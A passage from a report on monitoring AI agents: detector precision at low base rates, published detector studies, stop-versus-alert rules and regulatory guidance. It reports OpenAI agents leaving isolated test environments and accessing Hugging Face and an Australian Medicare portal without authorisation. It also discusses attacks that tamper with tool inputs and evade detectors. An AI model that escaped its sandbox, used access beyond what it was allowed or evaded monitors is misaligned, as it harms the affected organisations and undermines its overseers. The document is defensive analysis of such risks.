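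OpenAI had concentrated its chain-of-thought monitoring on internal coding and had no misalignment monitor running on these tests. It later replayed the recorded behaviour through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that this system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated test environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI also already knew what had happened when it expanded the system. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they did not act on an alert on 27 June.

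A case from September is better evidence of speed because the monitors caught it live. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

An OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, went unnoticed for far longer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, dates the access to 19 June 2026. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, up to 54 days later, after a review of past runs. On 10 September, the company emailed the agency that runs the portal, and staff there first saw the message almost 36 hours later. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI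 attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts".

The government's own systems had not detected the breach either, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said its investigation would also examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI could find the breach in August only because it still had the records from June. Under the default 14-day retention period in Vispute and Kadam's software, the trace would have been gone by early July.

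## How well do the detectors work outside their own tests?

Researchers usually test a detector on a set of runs in which bad runs are common, but a company's agents may go wrong only once in thousands of runs. At that rate, the detector's precision, the share of alarms that are correct, can fall from over 90% to below 1%, even if its recall and false-positive rate stay the same.

### Why rare failures produce mostly false alarms

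Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day and 10 of them are misdirected. A detector with 95% recall flags 9.5 of those on average. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless runs. Its precision is therefore 9.5/1,009.5, or 0.94%. Analysts who spent five minutes on each alarm would need about 84 hours to review one day's alarms.

The general formula is:

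precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

Here b is the base rate (the share of all runs that are misdirected), R is recall and F is the false-positive rate. Throughout the table, b is one in 10,000 and R is 95%.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Correct alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.94% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9.5 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9.5 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 9.5 | 90% |

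For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.0095%, or one false alarm for every 10,500 harmless runs. Better recall would hardly improve precision, because a detector that caught all ten bad runs but still flagged 1% of harmless ones would have a precision of 0.99%.

The base rate of one in 10,000 in this example is an assumption, because nobody has published a reliable figure for ordinary office agents. OpenAI's monitor raised at most about one moderate alert per 10,000 trajectories, which suggests that the assumed rate is not unreasonably low, but those were coding agents. If one run in 100 were misdirected, as might happen after a bad configuration change, the detector with a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 49%.

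A very low false-positive rate is also hard to demonstrate. If a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless runs, its true false-positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.0095% would take about 32,000 harmless runs with no false alarms. Several of the published tests used 300 or fewer harmless runs.

### TraceAegis at a realistic base rate

In the clinic test by Liu and colleagues, TraceAegis had a precision of 96.7% with DeepSeek-V3. It caught 289 of 300 abnormal traces and apparently raised about 10 false alarms on 300 harmless ones. If one run in 10,000 were bad, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 0.3%. At 100,000 runs a day, the detector would raise more than 3,300 false alarms daily.

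This estimate is calculated from the results table; the paper doesn't report it. It assumes that a company's runs resemble the test traces. Because it rests on only ten false alarms, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 6%, which would put precision anywhere from 0.6% down to 0.16%.

The base rate can also change which detector is better. When Yu and colleagues tested their fraud-style risk score, half the sessions were attacks. A simple keyword filter had an F1 of 0.40, against 0.76 for the risk score, because its recall was 0.25. But the filter's precision rounded to 1.00, against 0.90 for the risk score, and it stopped 68% of attack sessions. A company with very few attacks might prefer the filter for its higher precision.

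### When a detector recognises the task instead of the attack

Test scores can also mislead when a detector has seen the same tasks during training. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (May 2026), Sultan Zavrak of Duzce University in Turkey measured how much this affects a detector's score.

Zavrak's main data set, RAS-Eval, has 80 tasks, such as managing a calendar or searching a database. It includes 605 harmless sessions by agents running on eight models, and 3,797 sessions in which an attacker changed a tool's input, output or both. He described each session in two ways. One used metadata, which consisted of the tool names, the length of each response and a number calculated from the arguments. The other used content, which consisted of embeddings of the arguments and responses.

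He then trained eight kinds of model to separate attacked sessions from harmless ones. Three were graph neural networks, which pass information between linked tool calls. He linked consecutive calls, and calls where part of one call's result reappeared in the other's arguments. The other five models did not use these links.

The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on how common attacks are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare.

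Researchers often divide sessions into training and test sets at random, so sessions from the same task end up in both. Zavrak compared this with a stricter method that divided whole tasks instead, using 70% for training, 10% for deciding when to stop training and 20% for testing. The table gives AUROC for one of the graph networks.

| Information used | Random division | Separate tasks |
|---|---|---|
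| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

When the network had only metadata, it lost most of its apparent ability to detect anomalies on new tasks. Zavrak thinks it had learned to recognise particular tasks, because different tasks use different tools. Sanna's detectors failed similarly on unfamiliar models, and Abbasi and colleagues' detectors failed similarly on unfamiliar tools. A company that keeps giving its agents new work should therefore give more weight to results on tasks that were not used in training.

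The best detector on separate tasks was XGBoost, the decision-tree method that Yu and colleagues also used. It reached an AUROC of 0.975 on content embeddings, against 0.917 for the best graph network. Its input combined the embeddings of all the calls in a session, which discards their order. This suggests that most attacks in RAS-Eval are visible in the text of individual calls, so the data set is a weak test of whether detectors can catch runs where only the order of the calls is wrong.

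XGBoost flagged 92.7% of attacked sessions and 7.1% of harmless ones. If one session in 10,000 were an attack, about 0.13% of the sessions it flagged would be attacks. Random forest, another method based on decision trees, had a higher F1 even though it flagged 19.1% of harmless sessions. Those false alarms barely lowered its F1 because 86% of the sessions in the data set were attacks.

The type of attack also made a large difference. In one test run, a graph network detected 87% of the sessions in which the attacker had changed both inputs and outputs, but only 37% (21 of 57) of those with just a changed input. Changing one input, such as a file path, alters the embedding only slightly. A changed bank account number could be just as hard to detect. The program also read only the first 512 characters of each argument or response, so it would have missed an instruction at the end of a long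 bill.

On another data set, ATBench, which has short sessions and more than 2,000 tools, no model's AUROC exceeded 0.784. Random forest, the best of them, caught 61% of attacks and flagged 21% of harmless sessions.

Even the results on separate tasks may be too favourable. All the attacked sessions in RAS-Eval came from one model, glm-4-flash, while the harmless ones came from eight, so the detector may have partly learned that model's writing style. Zavrak found that metadata could not identify the model, but he could not rule out that the content revealed it.

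### A detector that called nothing harmless

In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2026) trained a language model to recognise attacks that unfold over several steps. The training data had 80,851 examples, including 35,026 synthetic traces he generated with Claude Sonnet 4.5. He then added 141 examples to fill gaps in the model's knowledge. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of 70 security questions rose from 43% to 74%.

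The model did much worse when it had to judge traces. Del Rosario gave it 15 malicious and 15 harmless traces and asked it to label each as benign, suspicious or malicious. It labelled 9 of the malicious traces and 10 of the harmless ones as malicious, and all the others as suspicious. Its false-positive rate was therefore 66.7%, slightly higher than the 60% of malicious traces it labelled correctly.

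The harmless traces that the model misjudged were routine. In one, an agent queried a database, made a PDF report and emailed it, which the model flagged as data theft. It also flagged a check of free disk space as an attempt to exhaust the system's resources.

Del Rosario attributes the false alarms to the training data, which he estimates was about 90% attack-related. He tried telling the model in a new prompt that most company workflows are harmless and giving it an example of one, but the results did not change. He proposes retraining the model on equal numbers of harmless and malicious traces, with a target false-positive rate of 30–50%. Even at 30%, a company with 100,000 runs a day would get about 30,000 false alarms each day.

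Fifteen harmless traces are too few to establish the rate, which could plausibly be from 38% to 88%. But the test does show that a model's score on a security quiz poorly predicts whether it can detect attacks in traces.

### A score of 98% for finding repetition

The results in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) look much better. The researchers, most of them at IBM, studied failures that produce no clear error signal. They collected traces from two multi-agent systems, one that answers questions about the stock market and one that researches and writes documents. They described each trace by 16 features, including the number of steps, the time taken and the amount of text the models processed.

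XGBoost correctly classified 98.0% of the stock-market traces and 94.8% of the research traces, with recall of 97.0% and 98.8% respectively. A method that learned only from normal traces was nearly as accurate on the stock-market system, at 96.5%, and reached 89.6% on the research system.

Pathak and colleagues' definition of an anomaly made the task easier. They labelled a trace anomalous if it contained an error, departed from the path an expert expected, or called any agent or tool more than once. The features included the total number of steps and the number of distinct steps, so a program could detect many repeated calls by comparing the two counts. About half of the anomalous stock-market traces contained a repeated call.

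The same definition would classify every normal working day of the procurement agent as anomalous, because the agent has to enter and pay more than one invoice. It would also flag the €45,000 fraud, but for the same reason it would flag an honest run.

XGBoost missed 13 of the 438 anomalous traces in the stock-market test. The anomalies it missed tended to be short runs that took a wrong path without repeating a call or causing an error, which is also how a run would look if an agent paid one invoice into the wrong account.

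Anomalies were also common, making up about 62% of the stock-market traces. The published figures imply one false alarm on about 270 normal traces. This is a good result, but the sample is too small to tell a false-positive rate of 0.01% from one of 2%.

Some failures leave even less for such a detector to find. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that an omission barely changes the shape of a run. It also cites a study of agents that falsely appeared to succeed at tasks in the τ²-bench benchmark. The study tested five language models as judges, each with five prompting methods, and no combination had an AUROC above 0.65.

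### Why the published scores cannot be ranked

These detectors can't be ranked by their reported scores. Pathak and colleagues' 98% is accuracy, while the fraud-style detector's 0.76 is F1, and the tests used different traces with different anomalies and base rates.

Scores on the same data set can be just as hard to compare. Trajectory Guard caught 86% of the RAS-Eval attacks, and Zavrak's XGBoost detector caught 92.7%. But Advani had not trained Trajectory Guard on any RAS-Eval sessions, whereas Zavrak's detector had trained on other tasks in the data set. Advani's test also included no harmless RAS-Eval sessions, so it gave no false-positive rate to compare.

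The ranking of detectors can change from one data set to the next, even within one paper. When Advani used language models as judges, GPT-4o Mini caught 96% of the RAS-Eval attacks and Gemini 1.5 Flash caught 91%. But Gemini caught all the failures from multi-agent systems, while GPT-4o Mini caught 79%.

Researchers also disagree on what counts as a bad run. TrajAD counts unnecessary steps as an error. Yu and colleagues count a session as an attack only if it ends in data theft or unauthorised use of a powerful tool. An agent that checks the same invoice twice would be anomalous under TrajAD's definition but would not be an attack under Yu and colleagues' definition.

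Many of the bad runs are artificial, and Advani acknowledges that relying on errors made by GPT-5 risks circularity. A detector may learn to recognise patterns specific to the program that made the errors, and these may not appear in real failures. The tests also cover a narrow range of work, with two agents in the main TraceAegis test and two systems in the study by Pathak and colleagues.

Most of the tests also use attackers who never adapt to the detector. A real fraudster whose first doctored bill failed could change the wording and try again. Yu and colleagues leave resistance to such attackers for future work. AttriGuard's developers tested it against attackers who adapted, and some got through.

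### A detector on live traffic at Uber

One system has been tested on daily work at Uber. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company had used the detector for more than ten months. It covers over 7,200 computers and more than 10,000 agent sessions a day, mainly from coding tools such as Cursor and Claude Code.

Once an hour, software on each computer collects the user's prompts, the agent's reasoning and its tool calls. A language model screens every session and passes any doubtful ones to a second model. The second model investigates them, and can look up a tool's source code, known attack methods and Uber's policies.

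Uber's analysts judged 34% of the alerts to be true, 17% to be true but not malicious, and 49% to be false. Precision was therefore 34% if only attacks count, or 51% if harmful mistakes count too. These figures are not comparable with the far lower 0.3% calculated for TraceAegis, because the events that Uber's system looks for may be much more common than one in 10,000 sessions.

The detector had better results on the Uber team's own benchmark, which was built from company data and contained 42 malicious and 260 harmless tasks. It caught 67% of the attacks and raised no false alarms. The two sets of results are compatible, because with no false alarms on 260 tasks, the true rate could still be about 1.2%, which would produce roughly 115 false alarms in 10,000 sessions. The team also reran three rival detectors on the benchmark, and the worst of them flagged 40 of the harmless tasks.

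On AgentDojo, the public benchmark that AttriGuard's developers also used, Uber's detector caught every attack and raised three false alarms on 93 tasks. Its recall on the other benchmark was 67%, and this difference is another reason not to compare detectors by scores from different tests.

In live use, analysts examined only the alerts, so their labels can't be used to count the bad sessions the detector missed. The main finds the team reports from live use are hundreds of cases in which passwords, keys or other credentials had left the company's network. These are simpler to detect than a misdirected sequence of actions, because a program can often recognise a credential in a single message.

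Before deployment, the Uber team also used a program that imitates a persistent attacker. It alters and combines known attacks, runs them in isolation and scores each one by how far it gets, how innocent it looks and how much damage it could do. It then makes new variants of the highest scorers. The team adds the successful attacks to the information its detector consults. This should strengthen the detector, but catching those attacks afterwards would not show how well it handles new attacks from outsiders.

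### A test that would settle the matter

A convincing test would run several detectors on the same live traffic at several companies. The agents tested would have to include ones that make payments and edit records as well as ones that write code. Each detector's developers would fix its settings beforehand, using only earlier traces. The test period would include new tasks, new tools and at least one change of model.

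Live traffic alone can't measure recall when failures are rare. A detector with 95% recall that faces ten bad runs a day misses one every two days on average. If reviewers read 1,000 of the unflagged runs each day, they would find a missed case about once in 200 days.

An independent team would therefore have to plant misdirected runs, using dummy accounts so that no money moved. If a detector caught 190 of 200 planted runs, its true recall for runs of that kind would probably lie between 91% and 98%. The planted runs should include honest mistakes, faulty configurations and stolen credentials as well as hidden instructions. Some should be slow, such as a fraud that pays one small invoice a day.

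The team should also attack each detector repeatedly, learning after each attempt whether the detector raised an alarm. They should report recall on the first attempt and after, say, ten or a hundred. If a detector had a one-in-three chance of missing each new variant, independently of the others, a fraudster with ten tries would have a 98% chance of getting at least one through. Alarms from earlier attempts might still warn the company in time.

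Harmless traffic is easier to collect. At a false-positive rate of 0.0095%, 100,000 runs a day would produce about ten false alarms daily and nearly 300 in a month, enough to estimate the rate fairly precisely. Analysts would have to judge every alarm without knowing which runs the team had planted. Two analysts should judge each case independently, because a vague task can leave it unclear what the clerk authorised.

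Finally, the test should include very simple detectors, such as a count of tool calls or a daily limit on payments to each supplier. Bad runs in some published tests were longer than good ones, so a detector that does no better than a count of tool calls may have learned only to spot long runs. The results should give each detector's correct and false alarms per day, and the share of bad runs it caught before the harmful step.

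## When should a detector stop an agent, and when should it only raise an alert?

An alarm prevents a loss only if it comes before the harmful step and something then stops the agent. Only 17.5% of respondents to the Salt Labs survey could stop an agent automatically. A company that can do so has to decide when to run its checks, and how likely it must be that the agent has been misdirected before an alarm interrupts the work.

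### Before a step, during the run or afterwards

| When the check runs | Delay to the agent | What it can still prevent | What it has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each tool call | Milliseconds for a fixed rule, often seconds for a language model | That call and all later ones | The earlier calls and the proposed one |
| Every few calls or minutes | None, if the agent keeps working | Calls made after the check finishes | The calls up to the check |
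| After the run | None | Payments and jobs that have not started yet | The whole run |

In the €45,000 procurement fraud, a check before call 2 would cover the proposed change of bank details but none of the split invoices. A check before call 9 could stop the second approval before any money left. After call 17 the evidence is complete, but the company must then act before the bank executes the payments. Waiting for more evidence does little harm until the first irreversible step, so the slowest and most thorough check belongs just before that step. Fixed rules are fast enough to run on every call.

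Early alarms are hard to get right. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors could tell runs in which the agent failed at its task from runs in which it succeeded, given the first 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each recorded run. It used 376 runs from coding tasks and 660 from simulated customer service. On the customer-service runs, no detector reached an AUROC of 0.70, even with the whole run. On the coding runs, one detector reached 0.742 after the first quarter, but a model that used only the size of the run reached 0.794, because failed runs tended to be shorter. A live monitor could not use size in the same way, since it doesn't know how long a run will be and so can't tell when a quarter of it has passed. Because the test was about task failure, the scores don't measure how early a detector would catch fraud.

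### A rule for stopping

Let p be the probability that a run is misdirected, L the loss that stopping it now would prevent, and c the cost of interrupting a harmless run. If the company lets the run continue, its expected loss is pL. If it stops the run, its expected cost is (1 − p)c, because the interruption is needless with probability 1 − p. Stopping is cheaper when:

pL > (1 − p)c, which is the same as p > c/(c + L)

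Suppose a needless interruption costs €20 in staff time and delay.

| Loss that stopping prevents | Stop when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| €100 | 16.7% |
| €9,000 | 0.22% |
| €45,000 | 0.044% |

A detector whose alarms are correct only 0.94% of the time is good enough to hold the €45,000 payment, because each hold would save about €420 on average and cost about €20. For an action that risks €100, a hold would save an average of 94 cents for the same cost, so the detector should only record an alert for someone to read later.

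The company can also solve the formula for L to find the amount at stake above which a hold is justified. If one run in 10,000 is misdirected, this threshold is about €200,000 with no detector. An alarm from this detector, which has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, lowers it to about €2,100. If the detector checks the run and raises no alarm, p falls to about 0.0005% and the threshold rises to about €4 million. Payments above that should wait for a person even when the detector finds nothing unusual.

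L shrinks as the run proceeds. Once the bank has paid three of the five €9,000 invoices, stopping can save only €18,000.

The formula requires p to be a real probability, and a detector's score usually isn't one. To convert a score of 0.9 into a probability, the company would have to count how often past alarms with that score were correct. The 0.94% is also an average over all alarms, and alarms about payments may be correct more or less often than alarms about file edits. Some losses, such as a leaked medical record, have no obvious price, so the company has to choose a figure or use a fixed rule instead.

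The formula also assumes that a stopped run does no further harm, but a reviewer may release a fraudulent payment. If reviewers recognise a share r of misdirected runs, the threshold becomes c/(c + rL). A reviewer who has dismissed a hundred false alarms may approve the next run without reading it, which lowers r. If reviewers catch one misdirected run in ten, the threshold for a €9,000 payment rises from 0.22% to 2.2%, and the 0.94% alarm no longer justifies holding the payment. A company with time for 50 reviews a day should use them on the alarms with the largest expected saving and log the others.

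Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause damage. If that damage costs d whether or not the run was misdirected, the threshold becomes (c + d)/(c + L). For example, an agent might be moving suppliers to a new ledger, with €9,000 at risk. If a half-finished move costs €500 to repair, the threshold rises from 0.22% to 5.8%. Waiting a few calls until the two ledgers agree would avoid most of that cost. The cost of a needless interruption, c, also varies. Holding a €45,000 payroll might cost €5,000 in late wages and complaints, so p would have to exceed 10% to justify stopping the agent.

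### Responses, from mildest to most severe

A stronger response has to prevent enough extra loss to cover its extra cost. If holding one payment costs €20 and pausing the whole run costs €200, the pause costs €180 more. With a 0.94% chance that the alarm is correct, the pause is justified only if it would prevent about €19,000 more loss than the hold when the alarm is correct.

The mildest response is to ask the user. The clerk can judge the split bill quickly if she sees the original bill beside the five invoices. The monitoring software should assemble that evidence from the trace, because the agent's own summary might repeat the fraudster's explanation. The company also has to decide beforehand what happens if nobody answers and who is allowed to answer, since a clerk can't waive the finance manager's limit. ASD, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, and five partner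 agencies recommend in joint guidance that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default. They also recommend that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs approval.

Holding one action requires a gateway that can keep a call waiting. Aegis, the gateway that Nian and colleagues tested, answers each call with "allow", "block" or "pending", and sends pending calls to a reviewer. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared test and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate per call, if the errors were independent, nearly one in five harmless 17-call runs would trigger at least one false alarm. An approval should cover the exact amount and account, or the agent could change them afterwards. The gateway should also tell the agent that the call is waiting and has not failed, because a persistent agent might otherwise look for another way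 to pay.

Pausing the run, as OpenAI's monitor can do with a coding session, stops all the agent's further calls. The surrounding program needs to save the run's state so that the run can resume after a false alarm. The pause control must also be outside the agent so that the agent can't switch it off.

Sub-agents and queued jobs may keep running after the main agent has stopped. The procurement agent might have passed part of its work to another agent, and the bank will execute a scheduled payment whether or not the agent is running. Each sub-agent and job should carry the identifier of the run that started it, so that the software executing it can check, immediately before acting, that the run hasn't been paused. An outside bank won't make this check, so the company needs a list of pending payments and someone authorised to cancel them.

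Pausing one run is usually better than shutting down every agent. In IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, Jared Phipps of JetStream Security compares a full shutdown to closing an assembly plant because one machine had a fault. JetStream sells software that isolates and restarts single agents, so he has a commercial interest in this view. He also says that a rogue agent is more often stuck in a loop than carrying out a grand attack, and a restart is a reasonable remedy for a loop.

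An intruder who has stolen the agent's key can keep sending requests after the company pauses the agent, so the company must also withdraw the agent's credentials. This is straightforward if every agent has its own account, but if the agent works under the clerk's identity, withdrawing them may lock her out as well. The company also needs a record of any keys the agent passed to sub-agents. Receiving systems must check permissions at every request. In one of ASD's scenarios, a customer-support agent keeps using stored authorisation decisions after an attacker has taken over one of its components. If keys expire when a task ends, any key the company overlooks will stop working then.

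Reversing the changes takes the most preparation. The company needs the old values, a list of everything the run altered and the order in which to undo the changes. In the procurement case, an accountant would first cancel the scheduled payments, then withdraw the approvals and invoices, and then restore the old bank account. Restoring the whole ledger from that morning's backup might be quicker, but it would erase everyone else's work that day.

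Some changes cannot be undone. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal.

It can also be hard to tell where the damage began. Zhao and colleagues gave eleven language models 126 failed runs and asked each model to identify the step that decided the failure. The best, GPT-5.5, was right 45% of the time. In separate tests, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 were right 45% to 50% of the time. An accountant should therefore review every change in the run, not just undo everything after the step a model identifies. In a survey by the monitoring vendor WanAware, cited by IT Brew, about 90% of IT leaders were confident they could find a rogue agent, but only 26% believed they could work out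 within minutes how much it had affected.

Before restarting the agent, the company should save the trace and inspect the agent's memory. If the fraudster's instruction is stored there, the agent may follow it again.

### Is it better to restrict the agent than to watch it?

Tuan and Sanyal would put most of the effort into fixed limits. They argue that monitoring a live agent "intervenes only after harm", and that human approval creates bottlenecks and shifts the checking to reviewers who may lack the expertise. They propose that, before deployment, the company define an "operational envelope" listing the actions the agent may take, the subjects it may deal with, the conditions that must always hold and the regulations that apply. The envelope also sets one of four levels of autonomy, from only suggesting actions to acting alone and reporting afterwards. The company then tests the agent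 against the envelope.

One reported example comes from a Vietnamese bank, where an agent that screened new customers ran in a trial alongside the normal process. The agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. The test system found the cause, a misconfigured rule that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A behavioural baseline would probably have included the faulty rule and so missed the error.

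Fixed limits are also more predictable than detectors. If the limit is €10,000, an engineer can confirm before deployment that the agent can't approve a larger invoice, and an auditor can repeat the test. A detector with 95% recall misses one misdirected run in twenty on average, and engineers can't know in advance which runs it will miss.

Monitoring comes too late when it only checks finished runs, but a gateway that adds up approvals and holds the second one can act in time. Restricting permissions can't remove the whole risk, because an agent needs some permissions that can be misused in combination. Taking away the right to edit bank details would have kept the €45,000 out of the fraudster's account. But an agent that processes invoices has to enter, approve and pay them, and those three rights are enough to split a bill and bypass the finance manager. A daily limit would catch that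 split, but not if a fraudster spread the invoices out at one a day.

Companies may also struggle to tell which permissions an agent doesn't need. Zhao and colleagues tested automatic audits on 1,187 agent configurations. Marking every permission as excessive gave an F1 of 0.601, while a scanner with fixed rules reached 0.654 and a language model reached 0.695. Other language models supplied more than half of the answers treated as correct, so these scores partly measure agreement between models.

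At the third of Tuan and Sanyal's four levels of autonomy, the agent acts within its limits and asks for help when its confidence falls below a threshold. This prevents mistakes only when the agent's confidence is low, and the procurement agent could be entirely confident that the bill was genuine.

The case for restriction is strongest for permissions the agent never uses and for large payments that nobody can recover. Removing an unused permission has almost no downside and doesn't require an estimate of p. Limits also mean the detector has to interrupt fewer runs. If a fixed rule caps payments to any one supplier at €10,000 a day, L can't exceed €10,000 for that supplier on that day, and the threshold for stopping rises to 0.2%. Anomaly detection then has to handle only the combinations that the limits don't cover, where even a weak alarm can be useful. In July, ASD (2026) likewise recommended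 combining minimum permissions, human approval of high-impact actions and continuous monitoring.

### What official bodies ask for

Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote the joint guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The guidance recommends anomaly detection, based on rules or behavioural baselines, that can "trigger alerts or pauses". It also recommends that software automatically reduce an agent's permissions if the agent behaves unexpectedly, and that a person approve any high-impact action or request to delete logs.

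All of this guidance is non-binding. ASD and its partners also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, that would rule out an agent that pays €45,000 bills. In one of their scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a procurement agent and approves payments with the agent's permissions, without triggering any alerts.

Australian government agencies face firmer requirements. On 4 June, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced an addendum on agents to the government's technical standard for AI. Under it, agencies must monitor agents continuously, which may include monitoring the sequence of their actions. The addendum recommends, but does not require, a "control tower", a central system for overseeing all agents. Agencies must also have a person oversee the system and be able to intervene when necessary, for example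 when an action is irreversible or high-risk. Neither the addendum nor the joint guidance sets a detection rate, a false-alarm limit or a probability at which a monitor should stop an agent.

Singapore's guidance comes closest to linking a detector's alarm to a decision. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's media and technology regulator, IMDA, asks organisations to define checkpoints that need human approval, such as high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, boundaries set by the user and outlier behaviour. Because outlier behaviour is included, an unusual run could require approval even if every step in it were permitted.

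Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that a person be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. High-risk systems include those used in hiring or credit scoring, but probably not an agent that only pays invoices. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and the first of them now apply from 2 December 2027.
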